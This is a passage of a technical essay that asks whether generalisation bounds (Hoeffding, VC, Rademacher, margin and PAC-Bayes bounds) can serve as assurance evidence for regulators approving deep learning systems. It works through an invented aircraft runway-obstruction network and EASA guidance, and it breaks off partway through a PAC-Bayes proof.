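# Generalisation bounds as assurance evidence for approving deep learning systems

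## What a generalisation bound says and what an approval needs

A deep learning system gets most of its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose a neural network, which is a formula with very many adjustable values called parameters, and a training procedure changes those values until the outputs match the correct answers on labelled data. Nobody writes rules for the task, so an inspector has none to check. Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics that owes much to a 1971 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, addresses how well the trained network will do on data not used in training. The field's characteristic result is the generalisation bound, a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a trained model will be wrong on new data from the same source as its training data.

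A generalisation bound and a regulator's approval decision concern rather different things, which causes most of the difficulty in using one as evidence for the other. A safety regulator might still want a bound because it seems to cover cases that nobody has tested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has already asked for generalisation bounds in its guidance on machine learning.

### Training error, true error and the gap

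In an invented example, a camera on an aircraft photographs the runway during the landing approach, and a network with 25 million parameters judges from each image whether the runway is clear. The developers trained the network on 100,000 labelled images and kept back another 20,000, from 200 landing approaches, to test it after training. The requirement, also invented, is that the developers show at 95% confidence that the network errs on at most 1 image in 1,000.

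The *training error* is the share of the 100,000 training images on which the finished network gives the wrong answer, which anyone with the images can count. The *true error* is the rate at which the network errs on new cases drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution specifies how probable each possible image is, including how often there is haze, the sun is low or a vehicle stands on the runway. Nobody can count the true error, because most of those images do not exist yet. The *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error. If the training error is 0.02% and the true error is 0.5%, the gap is 0.48 percentage points, and the true error is five times the maximum the requirement allows, even though the training error is only a fifth of that maximum.

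EASA defines the gap in nearly the same way, as the absolute difference between "out-of-sample" and "in-sample" error. Its formula measures in-sample error on the training set, but its glossary also counts the validation and test sets as in-sample data. The two definitions could give quite different errors for the runway network, so a developer who reports a gap has to state which images the in-sample error was measured on.

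Nearly all the standard bounds also require the data to be *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that every image comes from the same distribution. For a bound on the true error, this must be the distribution that defines that error. Independent means that seeing one image does not help you predict the next. Film from a landing approach badly violates independence, because frames a fraction of a second apart show almost the same scene. The 20,000 held-out images are closer to 200 scenes photographed 100 times each than to 20,000 different scenes.

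### Hoeffding's inequality, and where it stops

Much of the later theory builds on an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose someone fixes a model first and draws n i.i.d. examples afterwards. Call the share of those examples on which the model errs its observed error. Then for any ε greater than zero,

P(true error − observed error ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The reasoning is the same as for an opinion poll. Each example is an independent trial in which the chance of an error equals the true error. The observed share of errors can be far too low only if unusually many trials happen to be error-free, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

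The two Greek letters do different jobs. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is how far the true error may exceed the observed one before the limit counts as broken. The confidence parameter δ (delta) is the probability that the limit breaks anyway, because the draw of examples happened to be a flattering one. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε turns the inequality into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

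true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

A confidence of 95% means δ = 0.05. With n = 100,000 the square root comes to 0.0039, or 0.39 percentage points. Confidence is cheap: cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million only raises the added term to about 0.83 points. Precision is expensive, since halving ε takes four times as many examples. To bring ε down to the 0.1 points that the runway requirement allows, n would have to be about 1.5 million, and the model would have to make no errors at all on any of them. (Hoeffding's formula takes no advantage of the fact that errors are rare. Sharper formulas do, and confidence limits computed directly from test data come out much better.)

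EASA states explicitly that the probability δ is taken over possible data sets of a fixed size. If δ is 0.05 and a thousand developers each fixed a model, drew fresh data and computed the limit, the limit would be false for at most about fifty of them. A regulator who sees only one of these results cannot tell whether its limit is false. A δ of 0.05 does not mean that the network errs on 5% of images or, strictly, that this particular network has a 95% chance of being good enough.

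All of this holds for a model fixed before the examples were drawn. The runway network does not meet that condition for its training images, because training used them to choose its parameters. Its answers on those images are not independent trials, so the argument above does not apply to them.

A small example shows how much damage this does. A thousand networks, each guessing at random with a true error of 50%, are tested on ten images. For a network chosen before the test, Hoeffding's inequality caps the chance of a perfect score at 0.7%, and the actual chance is about 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the thousand gets all ten right is about 62%. A developer who looks at the results, keeps the best network and quotes the inequality will therefore quite often have a network that guesses at random but has a perfect score. Training a network with 25 million parameters searches through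 far more than a thousand candidates.

An extreme case is a program that stores the 100,000 training images with their labels and answers "clear" to everything else. Its training error is zero. Putting that zero into Hoeffding's formula would give, at 95% confidence, a true error of at most 0.39%. But the true error is the share of new images in which the runway is blocked, and the training error does not limit that share.

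There are two ways to deal with this. One is to keep some data out of every choice that goes into the model, as the developers did with their 20,000 images. The network is then fixed before it is tested on those images, so the inequality applies again, provided the images are independent. The other is to keep using the training error and add a term to the bound that accounts for how much freedom training had in choosing the network. The theorems usually called "generalisation bounds" take the second approach.

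### The parts of an approval

An approval is any official permission that a system needs before use, such as certification of aircraft equipment, a licence, or authorisation to sell a medical device. The *applicant* is the organisation that asks for it and supplies the evidence. The regulator sets requirements and decides whether the evidence meets them. A *means of compliance* is a regulator-accepted way of meeting a requirement, so the applicant and regulator don't have to argue each case from scratch.

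EASA stresses that its concept paper of March 2024 is early guidance and not yet definitive, and EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August. The 2024 paper consists largely of objectives that begin "The applicant should", many of them followed by an "anticipated" means of compliance. One objective is that the applicant evaluate the trained model on the test data and document the result; the means of compliance adds that the measured performance should be fed back into the safety assessment. Applicants must often work out for themselves how to meet an objective. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes. An applicant who wanted to use a generalisation bound would therefore have to propose it and defend it.

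A generalisation bound would also be a new kind of evidence. EASA explains that safety assessments for conventional aviation software do not quantify the reliability of the code itself. They assign random failure only to hardware, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out of the software. A trained network does not fit this scheme because it normally gives some wrong answers even when every step of development went to plan, so someone has to quantify its error rate.

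The number has meaning only for a specified domain. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions under which the system is approved to work. For the runway network, these might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways and a normal angle of descent. EASA includes in the ODD both the range of each operating parameter and its distribution. The distribution matters because the ranges alone do not determine the true error. Suppose the network errs on 0.05% of images in good light and on 1% when the sun is low. If low sun accounts for 2% of images, the true error is about 0.07% and the network passes. If it accounts for 10%, the true error is about 0.15% and the network fails, even though every image is still within the permitted ranges.

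An *assurance case* combines these parts into a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts such an argument from a contract that requires the system's output to satisfy certain guarantees whenever certain assumptions about the surroundings hold. Since no one can prove this for every possible input, Burton replaces it with an acceptance criterion. The system must satisfy its guarantees on at least a set share of the inputs that meet the assumptions, with each input weighted by its probability in the ODD.

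If the guarantee is "the answer is correct" and the minimum is 0.999, Burton's criterion is the runway requirement, and its left-hand side is one minus the true error. A generalisation bound therefore fits directly into this one place in an assurance case. But it fits only if the distribution in the theorem is the distribution of the ODD, and Burton holds that nobody can ever characterise that distribution perfectly for complex systems such as automated driving. Landing approaches are more regular than street traffic, so the runway developers may be able to characterise theirs more accurately, but they face the same problem.

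### Average error and harm

Even a perfect limit on the true error would leave much of the regulator's question unanswered. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that an authority might ask an applicant early on what decision the system may influence, what it should not be used for, what risk it introduces, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. These questions are about consequences, which the true error does not measure because it is an average over images that weights every mistake equally.

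The runway network's mistakes are not equally serious. Calling a clear runway blocked leads to a go-around, in which the crew break off the landing and try again, whereas calling a blocked runway clear may destroy the aircraft. Suppose the runway is blocked in 1 image out of 10,000. A program that always answers "clear" then has a true error of 0.01%, a tenth of what the requirement allows. A bound certifying that this program meets the requirement would be correct, even though the program misses every obstruction.

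Bounding the rate of each kind of mistake separately is the obvious fix and a good one, but it needs more data. Only images of blocked runways count towards n for the rate of missed obstructions, and such images are scarce. Developers can stage more of them, but must then report the miss rate on its own, because an overall error rate from a collection in which half the runways are blocked describes a distribution that no airport has. Separate bounds also roughly fit aviation practice. EASA looks for an empirical probability for each way of failing that matters to the safety assessment, and the main principle of such assessments is that more severe effects must be less probable.

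Burton notes that a safety requirement may limit the number of successive errors as well as the average rate. At 100 images per approach and a true error of 1 in 1,000, isolated errors would affect about one approach in ten, and a simple rule that waits for several frames to agree would remove nearly all of them. The same true error could instead come from one approach in a thousand being wrong in every frame, and no such rule would help.

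The waiting rule is one example of a safeguard between a wrong answer and an accident. There are usually others, such as software that checks the output, a second sensor, or a pilot looking out of the window. Burton therefore uses the term safety-related failure only for a wrong output that later processing does not sufficiently compensate for, so that it can lead to an unsafe action. A bound on the network's error contributes to that analysis, but how much depends on how well the safeguards work on the images the network gets wrong, which may well be the images that a pilot also finds hard.

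For the runway network, this leaves three questions. Why do the classical theorems give no useful limit for a network with 25 million parameters and 100,000 training images, even though they account for the choice of model? What requirements would a bound have to meet on its data, its distribution, its size and the kind of error it covers before a regulator could count it as evidence? And if the developers already have 20,000 images not used in training, can theory add anything to what they can learn by testing the network on those images?

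## Why uniform convergence bounds are vacuous for large networks

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model fixed before the data are seen, but training uses the data to choose the model. The classical remedy is a *uniform convergence bound*, which holds simultaneously for every model that training could have chosen, and therefore for the one it returns.

The remedy loosens the limit, because the limit now has to hold for even the least favourable model in the class. The class that contains the runway network also contains networks that have memorised all 100,000 training images and do no better than chance on other images.

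### Counting the models in a class

Suppose the class contains N models. For each one, Hoeffding's inequality caps the chance that the observed error is too low by ε or more at exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the *union bound*. So the chance that any of the N models breaks its limit is at most N exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε as before gives a limit for whichever model training picks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

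true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For the thousand networks that guess at random on ten images, the added term at 95% confidence is 70 percentage points, so a developer who keeps the network with the perfect score can claim a true error of at most 70%. The claim is now correct, since the true error is 50%, but it is useless. With 1,000 images the term falls to 7 points. Adding candidates increases the term slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N, which only doubles when N goes from a thousand to a million.

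The runway network belongs to a finite class too, because a computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of binary digits. With 32 digits per parameter there are 2 to the power of 800 million possible networks, and ln N is about 555 million. For 100,000 images the added term is about 53, so the theorem limits the true error to the training error plus 5,300 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so this bound is vacuous. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 2.8 trillion images.

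This way of counting is wasteful. Changing the last binary digit of one parameter hardly ever changes a decision about a runway, but the formula counts the result as a different network.

### Counting patterns of answers

A better count ignores differences between networks that give the same answers. The *growth function* Π(m) is the largest number of patterns of yes-or-no answers that a class of models can give on any m inputs. Only 2^m patterns are possible, so Π(m) is finite even when the class contains infinitely many models.

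Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that the growth function can take the place of N. The step needs some care, because two networks that agree on every training image may disagree on new ones. The proof therefore compares the training images with an imaginary second set of n images from the same distribution. A network whose training error is far below its true error will probably also do much worse on the second set than on the first, and this comparison involves only 2n images. Networks that agree on all 2n are interchangeable for the purpose, so Π(2n) counts every case that matters. Textbooks differ in their constants. In one common version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

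true error ≤ training error + √( (ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

For example, suppose a program answers "clear" whenever an image's average brightness is above a threshold, and training chooses only the threshold. The formula with N fails because there are infinitely many possible thresholds. But if 200,000 images are ordered by brightness, a threshold can split them in only 200,001 ways, so with 100,000 training images the added term is 1.3 percentage points. The program would judge runways badly, but its training error would be a fairly accurate estimate of its error on new images.

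The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, condenses the growth function into one number, d. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the models can produce every possible pattern of answers. The brightness rule has d = 1. It can give either answer on a single image, but with two images no threshold makes the darker one "clear" and the brighter one "blocked". In any class, Π(m) equals 2^m until m reaches d and grows much more slowly after that, to at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. Substituting this gives, whenever 2n is at least d,

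generalisation gap ≤ √( (d (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

The right-hand side becomes small only when the number of training examples is many times the VC dimension.

### What the formula gives for the runway network

Many image networks use the *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the maximum VC dimension of such networks, with W parameters in L layers, lies between one constant times WL log(W/L) and another constant times WL log W. It therefore grows with depth as well as with the number of parameters. Their explicit upper limit is about 6.7 billion if the runway network's 25 million parameters are in 20 fully connected layers of equal width.

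The lower limit holds for some network of each size, and a particular design could fall below it. But Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least the number of its parameters. Taking d as 25 million therefore probably favours the developers.

Even so, 2n is only 200,000, far below d. The class can therefore produce every pattern of answers on some set of 200,000 images, so Π(2n) is 2^200,000 and the added term is √(2 ln 2), or about 118 percentage points. The term stays the same for any number of training images up to 12.5 million. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 3.4 trillion images, or 34 billion landings at 100 images per approach. Reducing it to the 0.1 points in the runway requirement would take about 460 trillion images.

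Sharper theorems still require too many images. One version, which Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy restate in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019), removes the factor ln(2n/d) and makes the number of images proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², with an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, bounding the gap at one percentage point would still take 250 billion images.

Uniform convergence bounds can be vacuous even for networks that are small by current standards. According to Dziugaite and Roy, 72 units in a fully connected first layer are enough to make the bounds vacuous on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten training digits. Each digit has 784 pixels, so those 72 units have more than 56,000 weights.

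### Networks that fit random labels

The VC bound holds for every distribution, including one in which the labels are unrelated to the images. An optimistic explanation for its huge values is that they result from this generality. The class may contain networks that memorise but that training never finds, in which case a bound for only the networks that training can reach would be much smaller.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this hope by training standard image networks twice with the same settings, once on the original labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one. Random labels leave the networks no pattern to learn. The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million in a thousand categories. The error rates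 below are for training without the usual measures against overfitting.

| Network and data | Labels | Training error | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | real | 0% | 14.3% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | real | 0% | 23.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | real | 0.5% | 40.2% |
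| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 4.8% | 99.9% |

Training took only a small constant factor longer on random labels than on the true ones. The small Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, fitted all 50,000 random labels perfectly, and networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still reached zero training error, and their error on held-out images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

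Any bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the images has the same value for real and random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The bound is therefore just as large for the real labels, where the gap is only about 14 points.

The *Rademacher complexity*, a more refined measure than the VC dimension, fails in just this way. To define it, toss a coin for every training image and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Write each model's answer on image i as h(xᵢ), also +1 or −1. The complexity is the average, over all the coin tosses, of the best agreement that any model in the class can achieve:

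R = average of max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ).

A class that can fit any labels has R = 1, while R is close to 0 for a class that can do little better than chance. For a yes-or-no decision, a standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + R + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

R depends on the images the developers have, whereas the VC dimension depends on the worst set of images that anyone could construct. Using R improves the bound for networks that cannot fit noise. However, the random-label experiment measured almost exactly this ability to fit coin tosses, so Zhang and colleagues expect R to be about 1. The right-hand side then exceeds 100% whatever the training error is.

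A theorem in the same paper makes it likely that the runway network has this ability as well. A network with two layers and only 2n + d weights, where d now stands for the number of values in each input, can give any labels whatever to n different inputs. For 100,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels that is about 350,000 weights, and the runway network has 71 times as many. (The theorem concerns a specially built network, so it is not a proof about this one.)

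Regularisation, which covers techniques intended to reduce overfitting, does not restore the classical account either. *Weight decay* penalises large parameters, and *dropout* switches off random units during training. With both turned on, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of random training labels on ImageNet. When trained on real labels without regularisation, it classified 59.8% of held-out images correctly, where guessing would give 0.1%. One exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

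*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives an elementary argument that the set of models training effectively chooses from is not simple. If it were, the gap between training error and true error would have to be small. With random labels the true error is necessarily high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it is close to zero. This rules out the optimist's suggestion, because the same training procedure returns a good network on real labels and a memorising one on random labels.

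### Norms and margins

The two runs of the experiment do differ in one respect, the network that training returns. A bound that depends on measurements of that network could be small for one run and large for the other. The most popular measurements are the size of the network's weights and the confidence of its answers.

A classifier gives each possible answer a score and chooses the highest. The *margin* on a training image is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the wrong ones. If "clear" gets 7 and "blocked" gets 3 on an image of a clear runway, the margin is 4. A large margin suggests that a slightly different network would still give the same answer, but its size also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing a single decision. To compare margins across networks, we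 must first divide them by some measure of how strongly each network amplifies its input.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the *spectral norm* for this. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its matrix of weights can lengthen any vector of numbers. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a limit on how much the whole network can amplify a small change in the image. A further factor measures how far each layer lies from a reference matrix that someone chose in advance, and the product is the network's spectral complexity R_A. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every positive γ satisfy, apart from constants and logarithms,

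true error ≤ share of training images with margin at most γ + ‖X‖ R_A / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ).

Here ‖X‖ is the combined size of all the training images. It grows roughly as √n, so for a fixed network the middle term shrinks as 1/√n. The number of parameters appears only inside logarithms.

The proof again relies on counting, and the margin makes a finite count possible. Every network with limited norms is close to some member of a finite list, and the union bound gives a guarantee that holds for the whole list at once. A network's scores differ only slightly from those of its neighbour on the list, so the two give the same answer whenever the margin is large enough.

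The bound from Bartlett and colleagues improves on VC dimension in one respect, because it reflects how hard the data are. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with real and random labels. The raw margins looked much alike, but after division by the network's spectral complexity, they were clearly smaller for the random labels. The easier MNIST digits had far larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. The product of spectral norms also followed the measured generalisation gap closely during training.

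The bound is still useless as a limit on a deep network's error, mainly because it multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. Suppose the runway network has 20 layers, each with a spectral norm of 2. The product is about a million. If the images have length 1, the margins are 10 and the reference matrices are zero, the middle term is at least 30,000 for 100,000 images, before constants and logarithms. The bound has to allow for an input that all 20 layers amplify by the full factor of 2, although this would rarely happen with real images.

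Published evaluations agree with this rough calculation. Dziugaite and Roy found that the best Rademacher bounds of the time were vacuous for networks trained in the ordinary way on real data. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) described every margin bound then published for deep networks as vacuous, to its authors' knowledge. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) said the same of VC, margin and spectral-norm bounds for networks of the size people normally use on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The bounds can also vary far too much with the data. In a comparison in *Generalization Bounds for Magnitude-Based Pruning via Sparse Matrix Sketching* (2023), the true generalisation error changed by one order of magnitude between MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the older norm-based bounds changed by at least seven.

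*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) improves the bounds for networks with one hidden layer. Training often moves the weights only a short distance from their random starting values, so the bound uses the distance each hidden unit's incoming weights have moved instead of their size. It multiplies this distance by the size of the unit's outgoing weights and sums the results over all hidden units. A unit that moved a long way therefore adds little if it has little influence on the output. The complexity term grows only logarithmically with the number of hidden units, whereas several earlier bounds grew with the square root of that number.

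In Lei and Xie's experiments, the resulting bounds stay below 100% even for networks with many more parameters than training examples. This is an advance, but the bounds may still be hundreds of times the 0.1% that the runway requirement allows, and the theorem does not cover deep networks. Lei and Xie also prove a lower limit on the complexity of their class that matches the upper limit up to a constant factor, so calculating that complexity more precisely could not tighten the bounds much further. For deep networks, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) still describes bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity as often vacuous.

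### Bounds that grow as the data grow

A bound that is a thousand times too large might still be tolerable if it shrank at the right rate as the training set grew, because the applicant could at least show progress by collecting more images. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) checked whether norm-based bounds shrink at that rate.

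Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks five layers deep and 1,024 units wide on MNIST training sets of different sizes n. They updated the weights after each image and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The error on held-out images fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. These quantities are in the numerators of the bounds, and together they outgrew the √n in the denominator. As a result, the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues both grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

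At those rates, an applicant who collected 16 times as many images would have a network with less than a third of the errors but a bound at least six times as large. A regulator who relied on the bound would therefore prefer the worse network. Plain parameter-counting bounds are enormous, but they do fall as the data grow. The problem with the norm-based bounds was less severe when each training update used a larger batch of images. Still, a bound that can rise or fall with more data, depending on the batch size, would be awkward evidence for approval.

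### A task on which every two-sided bound fails

Better measurements might fix all these bounds, but Nagarajan and Kolter argue that in some cases every uniform convergence bound is vacuous, whatever it measures. They prove this for an artificial task.

Each input has a short part and a long part. The short part is 2y times a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, where y is the label, +1 or −1. The long part consists of D random numbers that are unrelated to the label, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. The classifier is linear, so it outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one step, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

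On a new input, the short part pushes the sum towards the correct answer by 4, and the long part adds noise that is small when D is large. If D is a thousand times n, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier errs on roughly 1 new input in 25,000. On a training input, the long part adds about 32 in the correct direction, because the weights contain a copy of its numbers. Training error is therefore practically zero as well, so the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

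Suppose the sign of every random number in the training set is reversed, while the short parts and the labels stay the same. The overlap now contributes 32 in the wrong direction and outweighs the 4 from the short part, so the classifier gets every mirrored example wrong. The random numbers have mean zero and each was just as likely to come out with the opposite sign, so the mirrored set is exactly as probable as the original.

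This makes *two-sided* uniform convergence bounds vacuous. Such a bound limits the difference between true and observed error, in both directions, for all the models in a class at once. It may fail on a fraction δ of the possible data sets, but these must be the same data sets for every model. If δ is at most a quarter, there is at least a one-half chance that neither a randomly drawn data set nor its mirror image is among them. The classifier trained on the original data set has a true error of nearly 0 but an observed error of 100% on the mirror image, so the bound on the difference must be nearly 1.

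Shrinking the class does not help. Even when Nagarajan and Kolter restrict it to classifiers that training returns, all with true error below a small ε, the best possible two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε. They found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its error on new points fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them.

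In this failure, the classifier looks much worse on the mirrored data than it really is, whereas regulators worry about classifiers that look better than they are. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided uniform bound, but they know of no simple way to make the existing techniques one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this reservation. Developers of a safety-related network might well use weight decay, so the theorem does not show that every uniform bound for the runway network must fail.

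Negrea and colleagues replied that uniform convergence can still do most of the work if one applies it to a different model. They compare the trained network with a *surrogate*, a model that resembles it but has forgotten some details of the training data. The average gap of the trained network is then the sum of these quantities:

- the true error of the trained network minus that of the surrogate
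- the generalisation gap of the surrogate
- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the trained network.

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle item, the surrogate's generalisation gap. The surrogate makes more errors on the training data than the original, but its gap is easier to bound.

Negrea and colleagues' main example is similar to the mirrored data set. The inputs are strings of binary digits, and the trained classifier errs only on strings that are outside the training set and match a training string with every digit flipped. With strings of 60 digits and 1,000 training examples, its true error is below one in a trillion, but a two-sided uniform bound is nearly 1 because the classifier gets every string in the flipped training set wrong. The surrogate keeps only part of each training string and averages over all the ways of filling in the rest. If it drops half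 of the digits, their formula limits the original classifier's average gap to less than 0.00001.

Uniform convergence can therefore still help explain why such classifiers work, but it is harder to see how an applicant could use the reply. In the first example, the distribution is completely known, so it is clear which digits to discard. In the second, a linear regression, the surrogate is built by removing the random noise from the training labels, which requires knowing that noise. Nobody knows which details of 100,000 runway images a surrogate should discard, and nobody could compute its average without a model of how such images arise. The result also bounds the average gap over many possible training sets, whereas a regulator must decide about one network.

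### Complexity measures as predictors

A measure of complexity could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, even when the bound built from it was far too large. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), using more than 40 measures and over 10,000 trained image networks. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* summarises their finding that margin bounds often go down as the generalisation error goes up when developers change the amount of dropout, the learning rate or the optimiser.

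Dziugaite and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that averages over many experiments can hide such failures, and they also judged the measures by their worst results. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, several other norm and margin measures in that study followed the error well when only the size of the training set changed, which suggests that theorists may be able to prove better bounds from them. A reliable ranking would help a developer choose between two networks, but it would not give a regulator an upper limit on the error of either.

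The search has been so hard for a mathematical reason. Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for networks with more than enough parameters to fit the data, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for all distributions and all training procedures. The memorising program in the runway example gives a similar intuition. Suppose two worlds agree on the 100,000 training images but differ on nearly all others. The same trained network may be excellent in the first world and terrible in the second. The bound is the same in both because it is computed from the same images and network, so it must be either far above the true error in the first world or below the true error in the second, which makes it false there.

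The result allows a bound to be tight for some data distributions and loose for others, which might be good enough for an applicant whose data come from a favourable distribution. Bounds that also take the training procedure into account face a similar, somewhat weaker restriction. Held-out images avoid the problem because they provide new information about the applicant's distribution.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a model class can be very flexible without harm as long as training has a soft preference for simple models that fit the data. On this view the random-label experiment is unsurprising, because training with such a preference produces a simple model when the labels have a pattern and a complicated one when they do not. Long-established theory other than uniform convergence can describe this behaviour. The term ln N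 came from dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among all N models. The union bound also allows unequal shares, so a theorem that assigns a larger share to simple models can give a much smaller limit if training returns one of them.

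## Tighter bounds from PAC-Bayes and compression

To use unequal shares of δ, the developers must divide it before they see any training images. Suppose they give each model h a share P(h), where the shares sum to 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

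If all N models have equal shares, ln(1/P(h)) is ln N, and the bound is the same one that gave 5,300 percentage points for the runway network. But for a model with a share of one in a thousand, the term is only ln 1,000, about 7, however many other models the class contains.

The shares form a probability distribution called the *prior*, which is in effect a guess about which models training will return. A poor guess loosens the limit but doesn't invalidate it, so the developers don't have to defend the prior as a true belief. However, they must choose it without using the images used in the bound. Otherwise they could wait for training to finish and then give nearly all of δ to the network it returned.

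### Short descriptions

One way to set the shares is by file size. Each model gets a binary description, chosen so that no description is the beginning of another. A model whose description has ℓ bits can then have a share of 2^(−ℓ), because these shares never sum to more than 1. Each bit adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the numerator of the bound. Writing out every parameter of the runway network takes 800 million bits and gives the same vacuous result as before, so the developers need a network with a far shorter description.

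In *model compression*, developers delete weights that hardly matter, round the others to a few permitted values, or train only a small set of numbers from which a fixed formula computes all the weights. The bound then covers the compressed network, which may answer differently from the original.

A network can also be described by a small subset of its training images, an approach called *sample compression*. This works if a fixed procedure would return the same network from that subset alone. The network's error can then be measured on the remaining images.

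### The PAC-Bayes theorem

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend the idea of a prior to a whole distribution of trained models. After training, the developers choose a second distribution Q over networks, called the *posterior*, although they need not compute it by Bayes's rule. A common choice is the trained weights plus random noise. Q defines a *randomised* classifier, which draws a new network from Q for every image it classifies. Its training error and true error are averages over the networks in Q.

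The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = average, over networks h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q concentrates on networks that P gave little weight. Because it uses natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If Q puts all its weight on a single network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the penalty in the earlier bound.

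Spreading Q over more networks reduces its KL divergence from the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to a million networks. If Q picks just one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If training finds a thousand that work equally well and Q covers them evenly, the divergence is 6.9 nats. A network that still works when its weights change slightly therefore allows a smaller divergence than one that needs every weight to be exact.

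Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, credit David McAllester with the theorem and Andreas Maurer with tightening it in 2004. In its tighter form it says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(training error, true error) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The lower-case kl on the left is the same divergence applied to two error rates, q and p:

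kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

To get a limit on the true error, one finds the largest p for which the inequality still holds. The proof has four steps:

1. For a single model fixed in advance, the average of exp(n · kl(training error, true error)) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n.
2. The prior does not depend on the training set, so the same limit holds after averaging over all models in P. That average over P can therefore exceed 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets.
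3. For any quantity f, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over P. This holds for every Q, including one chosen after training. Here f is n · kl(training error, true error).
4. The kl of two averages is at most the average of the kl, so the limit also applies to the average error rates. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

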